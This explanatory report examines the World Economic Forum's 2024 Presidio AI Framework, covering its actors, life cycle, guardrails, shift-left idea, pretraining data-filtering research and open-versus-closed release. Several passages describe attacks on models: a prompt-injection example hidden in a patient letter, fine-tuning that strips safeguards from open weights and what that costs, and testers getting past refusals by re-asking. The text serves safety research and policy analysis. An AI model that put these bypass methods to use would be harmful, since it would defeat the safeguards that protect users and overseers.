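# The World Economic Forum's Presidio AI Framework (2024)

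## What is the Presidio AI Framework, and whom does it make responsible for what?

The Presidio AI Framework is a voluntary scheme for safely developing generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, sound, video or code. The World Economic Forum, the non-profit that runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, published it with IBM Consulting in January 2024 as a 15-page briefing paper. It concentrates on foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. The framework divides the life of such a model into phases, sorts the people around it into four kinds of actor, and urges them to put safeguards in place early.

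The roles matter because several organisations usually stand between the laboratory that trains a model and the person who reads its output. The framework assigns clear responsibilities to the laboratory and to the firm that adapts the model to a task, but not to the organisation that then puts the adapted model into daily use.

### From the summit to the paper

The Presidio is the part of San Francisco where the World Economic Forum has its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The centre held a summit on generative AI there on 26–28 April 2023 with the non-profit AI Commons, and more than 100 people attended. One of the four co-chairs was Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics (World Economic Forum, *Breaking Down Barriers*, 2023), so IBM was involved in the project well before it helped to publish the framework. On 14 June the Forum published the summit's 30 proposals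 as *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023). The next day it launched the AI Governance Alliance to work out practical guidance on designing, developing and deploying generative AI (World Economic Forum, 2023).

The alliance, now called the AI Global Alliance, divided its work among three groups, covering safe systems, business applications and regulation. In November 2023 it held its own summit in San Francisco. The World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023) reports more than 200 attendees and lists the trade-offs of open-source models among the topics. Li (2024), in *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies*, says the summit laid the groundwork for the alliance's first publications. Each group wrote one briefing paper, and the World Economic Forum (2024) released all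 three at Davos on 18 January. The safe-systems group wrote the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024).

The framework is easy to confuse with the Presidio recommendations because they share a name. The recommendations are 30 short paragraphs that the summit's participants addressed to nearly everyone, from developers and legislators to schools. Sixteen concern the development and release of models, and the rest range from a common registry of models to the preservation of under-represented languages. The framework does not cover this wider social agenda, but it has a sequence of phases and a list of roles, which the recommendations lack. It also keeps some of their ideas. In the first recommendation, the participants called for precise, shared terms, and in the seventh they wanted developers to plan a responsible release from the moment they conceive a project.

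The list of contributors begins with three members of the Forum's staff and seven IBM employees. About sixty working-group members commented on drafts. They came from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, many universities, EleutherAI, a non-profit that researches and builds open models, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic is listed, although both are among the companies to which the framework would assign most duties. Anna Makanju, then an OpenAI vice-president, does appear on the alliance's steering committee in the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024). The drafters also thank interviewees without naming them, so readers cannot tell from the list who else was consulted.

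The paper is not binding. There is nothing to sign and no test of compliance, and the paper opens with a disclaimer that its results do not necessarily represent the views of the World Economic Forum or its members. Government regulation is outside its scope, and a checklist for applying the framework is left for future work. In October 2024 the Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* advised governments to assess existing frameworks, such as Presidio and the AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and to encourage companies to adopt them.

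### Four problems and three components

The Presidio AI Framework starts from four problems. One is "fragmentation", the lack of any view of a model's whole life, from first design to daily use, which leaves people with a partial picture of how the model was made and what could go wrong with it. Another is vague definitions. Frontier developers have no common understanding of what safety means or what counts as red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weak points).

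There is also confusion over guardrails, the framework's term for safeguards, which can be technical tools or procedures that people follow. The Presidio AI Framework describes agreement that guardrails matter, but much less clarity about who is responsible for them, how well they work, and at what stage each one belongs. The remaining problem is access to a model's components. When a creator publishes them, including the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), more people can study the model and build on it, but the risks may grow and the guardrails may become less effective.

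These are mostly problems of coordination and information. The Presidio AI Framework also mentions grave misuse, such as deepfakes and the creation of harmful biological compounds, but does not estimate how likely or how damaging such misuse would be.

The Presidio AI Framework has three components. The "expanded AI life cycle" is a map of phases and actors, and it almost entirely determines who is responsible for what. "Expanded risk guardrails" are safeguards for particular phases on that map. "Shift-left", a term from software engineering, means moving tests and safeguards to an earlier phase.

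### The four actors

A hypothetical example shows how the roles work. A laboratory trains and releases a language model. A software firm adapts the model to summarise patients' letters. A hospital builds the summariser into its electronic records system, and clinicians read the summaries before seeing a patient.

The laboratory is the model creator, which the World Economic Forum holds responsible for all of a model's design, development and release. The software firm is the model adapter, which tailors the model to a specific task before anyone integrates it into an application and can send feedback to the creator. The clinicians are application users, who reach the adapted model through an application or an API (an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model).

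The last role is the model user, a person or business that works with a model through the creator's own interface. The doctor in the example is an application user when working in the records system, but would become a model user by pasting a letter into the laboratory's public chat page. Only the laboratory's own safeguards apply there, without any that the software firm has added to the records system. This is why the Presidio AI Framework stresses guardrails in the building and release phases for people who use a model directly.

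Only the creator's definition contains the word "responsible". The Presidio AI Framework defines the other actors by what they do with the model. It sets out the adapter's duties later: the adapter should take account of the creator's documentation, add guardrails that suit the intended use, and document them for the application user. The two kinds of user have hardly any duties.

### The life cycle, phase by phase

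The Forum's life-cycle figure matches phases to actors. The right-hand column below adds the parties from the hospital case.

| Phase | Actor in the Forum's figure | Party in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Model creator | Laboratory |
| Building | Model creator | Laboratory |
| Release | Model creator | Laboratory |
| Adaptation | Model adapter | Software firm |
| Integration | Application user | Hospital builds, clinicians read |
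| Use | Model user | Only a doctor on the laboratory's chat page |

In the data management phase, the creator works out what data it may use. The framework provides a scale of data access (public data, data with consent, copyrighted material and private data) and a list of sources such as web pages, user content and sensor readings. The purpose is largely legal. For instance, a laboratory that wanted to train on posts from patients' forums would have to determine in this phase whether the patients had agreed.

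The building phase starts with design and with acquiring and processing data. The creator then trains the model and fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Human raters also rank the model's answers, and the creator uses the rankings to improve them. The phase ends with performance validation, an audit and an approval.

At release, the model's creator decides how much access to give. The Presidio AI Framework distinguishes five types of access, from a model that stays entirely inside the creator's organisation to one whose components are all public. The creator also decides what documentation and conditions of use will accompany the model.

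After release, a model can enter the use phase or the adaptation phase. In the use phase, model users type requests into the creator's interface or probe the model for vulnerabilities. In the adaptation phase, the software firm weighs the context and risks of its intended use, selects a foundation model and picks a technique. Prompt engineering leaves the model as it is and changes the wording of its instructions. Retrieval-augmented generation fetches relevant documents, such as a patient's earlier letters, and places them in the prompt. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small number of new parameters and freezes the existing ones, while full fine-tuning changes the model's own weights. The firm then builds, validates, audits and deploys the result. If the product summarises medical letters, the firm's assessment of risks ought to guide every later step, because omitting an allergy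 is far more serious than phrasing a sentence clumsily.

Integration follows adaptation. The Presidio AI Framework describes it in a single sentence as joining the model to an application, including developing APIs for downstream users.

### The hospital's missing role

The hospital does not fit properly into this scheme. It does not adapt the model, because the software firm has already done that, and it does not work through the laboratory's interface. The definition of application users includes those who reach the adapted model through an API, so, taken literally, it makes the hospital's IT department an application user, like the clinician who looks at the screen. That can hardly be the intended meaning. Integration is building work, but the only actor shown beside it in the figure is someone who uses the finished product.

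This work can go wrong in ways that neither the laboratory nor the firm controls. Suppose a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. The model may have dropped it, or the firm may have tuned the model too hard towards brevity. But the records system may also have cut off the end of a long letter before sending it, or filed the summary under the wrong patient. It may show the summary with no link to the original, so nobody checks. The framework doesn't make any actor responsible for testing for faults like these.

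The gap is partly defensible. The Presidio AI Framework's introduction excludes the implementation and use of specific applications, so the paper does not claim to cover the hospital's work in detail. The adapter's role could also be stretched to include that work, and the gap appears only when one organisation adapts a model and another builds it into a product. It is still awkward, because the paper itself criticises fragmented views of a model's life and unclear accountability.

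The EU's AI Act does name this party. Article 3(68), as Sayssa (2025) reports in *Downstream provider*, defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, whether the model is its own or comes from another company under contract. A hospital that builds a summariser into its own records system could well meet that definition. The World Economic Forum returned to the subject in an October 2024 paper, which acknowledged that actors often have overlapping or multiple roles and noted that some jurisdictions were considering whether to require actors to identify the points at which responsibility passes from one to the next. Such a rule would force the firm and the hospital to agree in advance who tests the connection between their systems.

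### Retirement

The Presidio AI Framework says in its introduction that it will address risk across a model's whole life, including its "eventual retirement". However, its life cycle figure has no retirement phase, and it assigns nobody the task of withdrawing a model. Other life cycles include this phase. The list in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ends with "retire/decommission", after a phase for operating and monitoring the system. *AI system lifecycle*, a guide on an Australian government site, has stages for both integration and retirement.

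The omission would matter to the hospital if the laboratory withdrew the model version that the software firm used to build its summariser. Somebody would have to warn the hospital, test the replacement on real letters, and decide whether the old summaries should stay in patients' files.

### Who checks the model

Besides the four main actors, the World Economic Forum describes validators, who work inside the creator's or adapter's organisation, and external auditors, who pursue certification of the model. These two groups test a model against defined metrics, evaluate its safety or certify before release that it conforms to requirements.

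The distinction is useful, but the Presidio AI Framework does not keep to it. It describes the model moving from design to "internal audit and approval" in the building phase, although auditors are by definition outsiders. The phrase may refer to the validators' work, with an external audit as an extra. A hospital told that a model has passed its audit would want to know which kind, because a laboratory's approval of its own model gives weaker assurance than an independent examiner's. The framework does not require an outsider to examine a model before its release.

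The participants in the 2023 summit had wanted something firmer. In recommendation 13 of the Presidio Recommendations, they called on policy-makers and businesses to create a step-by-step review of AI models and products before and after release, similar to the checks in clinical trials or car manufacturing. An independent auditor or an international agency would oversee the review. They added that a certification or licensing system could help limit the risks.

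The framework keeps the external auditor and the idea of certification, but only before release. After release, the checking falls mainly to the adapter, which should watch for signs that the model's performance is drifting. The framework drops the supervising agency and the public licence. It uses "licence" to mean terms that a creator attaches to a model to restrict its use. The laboratory in the hospital case would issue such a licence, whereas under the kind of system envisaged at the summit it might have had to obtain one.

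The change is partly due to a division of labour, since the Presidio AI Framework refers readers to the regulation group's paper for anything about government rules. Yet that paper, the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024), discusses neither the licensing of models nor an independent auditor for them. It lists the allocation of responsibility among actors in the life cycle as one of several "emerging tensions", with a note referring readers back to the Presidio AI Framework. Nine months later, the World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* returned to part of the idea, asking policy-makers to consider whether third-party certification is appropriate and necessary, and to encourage continuing independent audits.

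## Which safeguards does it recommend, and does it help to put them in early?

The framework requires no outside examination of a model, so safety depends mostly on the guardrails that creators and adapters choose to build. The World Economic Forum describes six widely used guardrails, two for each of three phases, and urges companies to add them as early as they can. Research since 2025 gives good support for one kind of early safeguard, which keeps specialised dangerous knowledge out of a model, but much weaker support for a general rule that earlier is better.

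### The six guardrails

In the building phase, the laboratory should have red teamers attack its model. They try to make it break its rules, invent facts, leak confidential text, or reproduce personal information and copyrighted work. They also try prompt injection, hiding a command in text that the model will process. In the hospital case, a tester might add a line to a patient's letter telling the model to leave out all medication. The World Economic Forum wants this done during fine-tuning and validation, while the creator can still change the model. It says red teaming works for known vulnerabilities but concedes that it may miss unknown risks, especially before mass release.

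The other building guardrail is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The laboratory uses the human raters' rankings to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, and then fine-tunes the main model to earn high scores from it. The paper warns that this can introduce new biases. If raters like short, confident summaries, for instance, the model may learn to leave out a doctor's doubts. The paper also warns that the method raises privacy and security questions about the generated data. Language models can take over some of the attacking and rating, which saves a lot of time but may introduce vulnerabilities that nobody has fully identified.

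At release, the creator should document what data went into the model, which decisions shaped it, and where it fails. The Presidio AI Framework recommends using templates for different readers, such as business owners and auditors, and naming someone to gather the facts in every phase. It is hard to decide which facts are useful and how much proprietary information to disclose. The creator should also restrict use through licence terms, tracking, incident reports, and tools that block harmful requests or answers. These restrictions depend on standards for licences and on high-quality blocking tools.

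The adaptation guardrails are drift monitoring and watermarking. To monitor drift, the software firm regularly compares the summariser's performance after deployment with what it expected. Performance might fall when the hospital changes the layout of its letters or starts to prescribe new drugs. The paper states no limit for this guardrail, but monitoring detects a decline only after some clinicians have read bad summaries. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that an algorithm can detect to identify the text as AI-generated. According to the paper, however, someone can remove the pattern or paraphrase the text.

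### Three shifts and the argument for them

The World Economic Forum describes three ways of shifting left:

- **Release to build.** The laboratory adds guardrails while it is building the model, and collects the facts for its documentation as it goes along.
- **Adaptation or use to release.** The laboratory adds further guardrails at release, sets norms for use, and publishes documentation that helps later actors to decide whether and how to use the model.
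- **Application to adaptation.** The software firm adds its own guardrails before the summariser reaches the hospital, drawing on the laboratory's documentation.

The paper gives three reasons for these shifts. First, it says early fixes cost less, a claim it takes from software engineering and applies to AI without giving any figures. Second, later actors have little influence over the base model. The software firm can tune the model or filter its output, but cannot change how the laboratory trained it. Third, powerful models now reach many people without technical skills, who may act on false output without checking it and cannot be expected to supply a missing safeguard themselves.

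If these premises hold, the laboratory should handle safeguards that require a change to the base model, but not necessarily the others. The laboratory may not know that anyone will use its model to summarise letters, and the software firm is better placed to test whether the summaries leave out allergies.

The paper is inconsistent about how early to add guardrails. Its executive summary calls for them "at the earliest stage possible", but the chapter on shift-left recommends them "where most effective" and mentions trade-offs with cost, creativity, privacy and accuracy. The second recommendation is easier to defend but harder to follow, because a company must already know where each guardrail works best, and the paper says the field has not settled that.

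### A patient asks for deletion

The paper's main example is a request to delete personal data, which people in some countries have a right to make. Suppose a patient described her illness under her own name on a public forum, and the laboratory collected the post for training.

The problem is easy to fix before training, because the laboratory can delete the post. It can also remove personal details without waiting for a request. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the developer removed sensitive personal information from all of the data for the model's initial training, and removed duplicate passages to make memorisation less likely.

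By the time the model is released, the post may have left traces throughout its weights, so the laboratory has no single record to erase. It can block answers that mention the patient, but this only hides what the model has learned. A full remedy may mean retraining the model without the post, which the Presidio AI Framework notes can be costly.

After adapting the model, the software firm has the same problem but is less able to solve it. It can filter the summariser's output, which the paper describes as challenging to do effectively. If the laboratory does retrain the model, the firm has to adapt and test the new version, and the hospital has to check the result. Data that the firm added itself is easier to handle. The firm can delete a letter from the documents the summariser looks up. If it used the letter for fine-tuning, it would have to repeat only its own training.

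The example supports the premise about cost, but the patient will usually make her request after training, when she discovers that the model can output information about her. The laboratory therefore has to remove personal data from everyone's posts before training. Its automated tools will miss some of that data, so it still needs a way to deal with what remains.

### The phase without a guardrail

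In this example, the best remedy is to clean the data, but the framework's guardrails start at the building phase, after data management, the earliest phase in its life cycle. None of the three shifts moves a safeguard into data management either. The gap is partly a matter of labels, because the life-cycle figure also lists data acquisition and processing as steps of building, but none of the six guardrails involves choosing what data a model learns from.

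O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) have since tested that step directly in *Deep Ignorance*, by removing text related to biological weapons from training data. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who belonged to the working group that commented on the Presidio paper, had the original idea for the project. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

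The filter first searched every document for terms on a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the dangerous topics. If a document contained two or more of the terms, a small classifier judged whether it was really about those topics. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the total. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. Retraining a finished model means repeating the whole training run, so this is some of the evidence on cost that the Presidio paper lacks.

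The team tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for knowledge useful for making bioweapons. When the models could not compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. They resisted up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood.

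Ordinary fine-tuning matters more to the software firm, which isn't trying to remove safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on encyclopedia articles, the late safeguards quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that filtering had kept out. This strongly supports early action, because someone adapting a model could remove a late safeguard without noticing.

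### Does filtering last, and does it scale?

Filtering seems to have a larger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only medical words and phrases. At the largest size, the word-and-phrase filter reduced the model's performance on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for the document filter. The word-and-phrase filter also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

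The protection is much less impressive when measured by the cost of undoing it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. The team estimates that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

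O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, but argue that an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data, since the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That is plausible for expert knowledge about weapons, but less so for viral proteins, whose sequences are available in public databases.

A more aggressive approach leaves the unwanted text out of ordinary training and also trains the model against it. In *DETER* (2026), the largest model treated this way needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical articles to recover, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. But 2.1 million is still only 0.01% of the tokens in the model's original training. Early safeguards can therefore be far more durable than late ones, but a determined person who has the model's weights can still remove them.

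### What filtering fails to prevent

A model can use knowledge it never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered the dangerous questions well. The software firm's summariser also gets information this way when it looks up a patient's earlier letters, so filtering the laboratory's training data does not control what the summariser retrieves. Circuit breaking, a method applied late that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, did help when the passage was supplied. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, although no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

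Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Earlier experiments found that models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, whereas rudeness or a readiness to help with a crime requires no particular facts. A model may even need to have seen harmful requests to recognise and refuse them. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

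It also fits the most direct test of whether introducing safeguards earlier is better. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful text with explanations of why it was harmful, rather than just deleting it, added examples of refusals, and in some versions tagged dangerous passages. They introduced this material at the start, after 20% of the training, or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. They trained one further model on safe text alone.

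With ordinary text generation, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe before any later safety training, and starting after 20% or 60% gave the best results. Starting immediately worked best when the researchers used the tags to steer the model away from harmful answers as it wrote. The best starting point therefore depended on how people would later run the model, which its creator may not know. The models were small, and those that started earlier also saw more safety material in total. Even the latest start came before the fine-tuning and red teaming that the Presidio paper treats as early. The study is therefore evidence against taking "as early as possible" literally, but not against building safety into the first stage of training.

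*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In one set of its experiments, a model could generalise from safe data to unsafe behaviour. Filtering and rewriting alone did not prevent that behaviour, but regular reflections on safety within the training text did.

Even a successful filter has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists expense, errors, the many languages of the internet, and text that is harmful in some contexts but not in others. *Position* (2026), a critique of alignment methods as tools for censorship, adds that a developer can use the same filters to suppress unwelcome facts or opinions. The premise that later actors cannot change the base model also counts against filtering early, because those actors cannot easily undo the creator's mistakes. The medical filter that Rathi and Radford tested would be a serious problem for the hospital,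 whose summariser needs basic medical knowledge, such as what penicillin is.

### Early and late safeguards together

Later fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards that were put in early. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), fine-tuning image generators weakened the safety gained from filtered data, even when the new images were all safe. *DataShield* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning data badly damaged the safety of some language models and hardly affected others, and that screening this data helped. However, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data which passes a safety screen can still make a small research model misaligned. The software firm should therefore test its model again after adapting it, however careful the laboratory was.

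Shifting left can fairly be read as adding early safeguards without necessarily removing late ones. The paper recommends drift monitoring, which can only happen after deployment, and guardrails from both the laboratory and the software firm. The experiments also support combining the two. But a company that keeps all its late safeguards pays for both sets, which reduces the promised savings. The paper offers no method for dividing a limited budget between early and late safeguards.

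Whatever the division, the software firm can choose sensible late safeguards only if it knows what the laboratory did earlier. Shift-left therefore depends heavily on documentation, and companies' record on this is poor. The Presidio paper recommends the Foundation Model Transparency Index as a model for documentation, citing its first edition, from 2023. The index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report a fall to about 41. They had changed the indicators and added companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Some companies did become more secretive, though, including AI21 Labs, which stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

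IBM, which helped to write the framework, scored 95 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the highest mark in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, they disclose nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses do much better on the index, with about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures on the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power. This may reflect demand from customers like the software firm.

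Training data is one of the subjects companies disclose least about, so the earliest safeguards are among the hardest to check. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data but gave no precise details of what they had removed or how they had judged the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still found that the documents published with models often omit how much data the developer filtered. Wan and colleagues add that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. A laboratory's high score on medical questions may therefore partly reflect answers the model had already seen, so the software firm would have to test the model on its own letters.

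## How does it treat open and closed release?

How well the software firm can test the laboratory's model depends on what the laboratory lets it see and change. The Presidio AI Framework arranges five release types on an "access gradient" from fully closed to fully open. It lists the safety benefits and dangers of each type but doesn't recommend any type. The scale provides useful vocabulary, but it makes publishing the weights look like one step among several, even though publishing them is the only step the laboratory cannot undo.

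### The five release types

Between the two ends, the laboratory can host the model behind its own interface, such as a chat page, offer an API, or let people download the weights. A fully open release adds the other components, such as the training data and code. The World Economic Forum lists these benefits and dangers:

| Release type | Safety benefits | Safety dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The creator controls use and can protect private data and intellectual property; responsibility is clearer | Outsiders see little of the design and can hardly audit it; few kinds of people contribute |
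| Hosted | The creator can block answers to sensitive requests, track use and support users | Much the same as for fully closed models; outsiders cannot tell how the model reaches its answers |
| API | The creator keeps control while users adapt the model, study it and help to find faults | Transparency is still limited, yet attackers can infer details of the model |
| Downloadable | Adapters and users gain transparency and can modify the model | Misuse is easier, and people may bypass guardrails; the creator struggles to track use; users get less support |
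| Fully open | Outsiders can audit the model most fully, and more people can improve it and its safeguards | Misuse is more likely; bad actors can use the weights to replicate the model; accountability is unclear |

Openness therefore helps scrutiny, participation and innovation, but it also increases the chance of misuse. The paper makes this warning conditional, saying that misuse "may increase" towards the open end if "vigilant oversight processes" are missing. But its own table says that the creator of a downloadable model has difficulty monitoring what people do with it. Oversight is hardest to provide where the paper considers it most necessary, and the paper names nobody else to provide it. It also says that each release type has its own norms, standards and guardrails, but doesn't list them.

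### Staged and restricted release

The Forum took the scale from Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which it cites in an endnote. Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, described six levels of release after reviewing systems from 2018 to 2022. The framework keeps five and drops "gradual or staged" release, in which a developer widens access over time while watching for misuse and studying possible harms. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

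The omission is understandable, since staged release is a way of moving along the scale rather than a point on it. But it leaves out a safeguard that fits the framework's emphasis on early action. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists staged deployment as one of five main kinds of technical safeguard for models with public weights, because the developer can still change its plans between stages.

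The French company Mistral used this route in October 2026 for Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. It opened an API preview on 6 October and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral trained the model further during those weeks, which raised its coding and cyber defence scores, and then published the weights, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Three weeks is a short time for finding harms, since Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

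The framework also leaves out gating, the choice of who may use a model, which Solaiman treats separately. Its five types describe only how people reach a model. A developer can admit everyone or only selected people, whether it hosts the model, offers an API or allows downloads. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, as the research organisation Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Outsiders used the model, so it was not fully closed, but calling it a hosted or API model would put it in the same category as models that anyone can pay to use.

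Gating access works far better when the developer runs the model than when users download it, because people who have the weights can pass them on. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the March 2023 release of Meta's first LLaMA model as an example of how hard such restrictions are to enforce.

### The hospital's model at each level

The World Economic Forum does not say which of its six guardrails remain effective at each level, so the answers below are inferences from how each guardrail works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* supports several of them.

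If the laboratory keeps its model fully closed, the software firm has nothing to adapt, so only the laboratory could build the summariser, and it controls all the guardrails. If the laboratory hosts the model, a doctor can paste a letter into a chat page, but the firm still can't build its product, which needs at least an API.

| Guardrail | Hosted or API | Downloadable or fully open |
|---|---|---|
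| Red teaming | The laboratory can fix a fault for everyone at any time | The laboratory can fix only new versions, and anyone may keep the old one |
| Human feedback | Users may trick the model; API customers may weaken the training if the laboratory offers fine-tuning | Anyone with a copy can undo the training by fine-tuning |
| Documentation | The firm must largely trust what the laboratory discloses | Outsiders can check claims against the model and, if it is fully open, against its data |
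| Use restriction | The laboratory can block requests and close accounts | The licence still applies, but anyone can switch off filters, and the laboratory cannot see who does |
| Drift monitoring | The firm can monitor an API model, but the laboratory may change it | The firm monitors a model that stays the same, and can stop monitoring |
| Watermarking | The laboratory can mark all output | Users can disable a mark added during generation; one trained into the weights is harder to remove |

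Before the weights are public, outsiders can get around most of the laboratory's technical guardrails but cannot remove them. Afterwards, anyone with a copy can attempt to remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that even training methods designed to resist tampering fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning, when independent testers attack them. The data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* lasted longer, but it is not one of the six guardrails. Some recent open models hardly need tampering. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers simply asked again, as they explain in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

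The summariser is no less safe if the firm downloads the model, because the firm has no reason to strip out the safeguards and can add its own. The hospital may benefit, because it could run the model on its own machines without sending patients' letters to the laboratory, an advantage that Kapoor and colleagues stress for healthcare. The laboratory also could not withdraw the version the summariser depends on. The added danger comes from other people who download the same weights.

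### What the scale hides

The framework's table lists access to weights as a danger of fully open models only, which is puzzling because downloadable models also give the weights away. A laboratory could conclude from the table that withholding its training data prevents people from replicating its model for harmful purposes, when anyone who has the weights can copy them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) divides models by whether their weights are public, and calls every model whose weights are not public "closed". The difference between downloadable and fully open models matters more for auditing than for misuse.

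Companies' own labels can be confused with the framework's levels. Amazon (2026) describes Ergo, a model for coding and office tasks that it released on 1 December, as "fully open-weights". On the framework's scale, publishing weights makes a model downloadable, but a fully open model also needs public training data and code. Amazon also sells access to Ergo through its Bedrock cloud service (Millward, 2026), so the same model occupies two levels at once. Any controls Amazon applies on Bedrock do not apply to downloaded copies, so the risk of such a release depends on its most open channel.

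A licence may not help much either. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model's licence allows free use unless a company sells hosting of the model. That condition protects Mistral's business, whereas licences in the framework are meant to prevent harmful use.

A larger weakness is that the scale ranks models by access and ignores capability. Large 4 succeeded on 39% of software tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training data, while Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5 succeeded on 85%. The framework places Large 4 closer to the dangerous end, but nobody could tell from that which model might do more harm. More open models used to be less capable. In Solaiman's review, language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end, and companies tended to close the more powerful ones, but a downloadable model with a trillion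 parameters doesn't fit that pattern.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, add that people may be unable to use a model even when it is available. They calculate that running Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B locally required chips worth at least $200,000, plus servers, which would deter many hospitals. A free chat page lets people with no technical skill, including malicious ones, use a closed model. Cost does little to stop attackers, though, because they can rent computing power. AISI estimates that one long simulated cyberattack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's advertised prices, and about $85 with Opus 4.5, which got further.

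### How much risk does an open release add?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that public weights let more people decide what a model may do, make research easier to reproduce, and reduce dependence on a few companies. They also argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, web searches or older software. By this measure, an open model adds no risk by repeating biological facts from Wikipedia.

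Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing the added risk from open models has six steps. An assessor names a specific threat and who would carry it out, estimates the risk without open models, and examines the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could meet it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In their own two trials, open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but added greatly to the risk from fake sexual images of real people. People could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular victim and run it on a phone or laptop.

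The method is more precise than the framework's general warning. It involves checking how well closed models' safeguards work in practice, rather than assuming that these models are safe. Its designers admit that it cannot weigh benefits against risks or deal with unforeseen dangers.

The added risk partly depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and the estimates vary:

- On a broad index of capabilities, the average lag in the first months of 2026 was four months, according to Epoch AI.
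- On cyber tasks, AISI measured four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The list of findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for October 2026.
- *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

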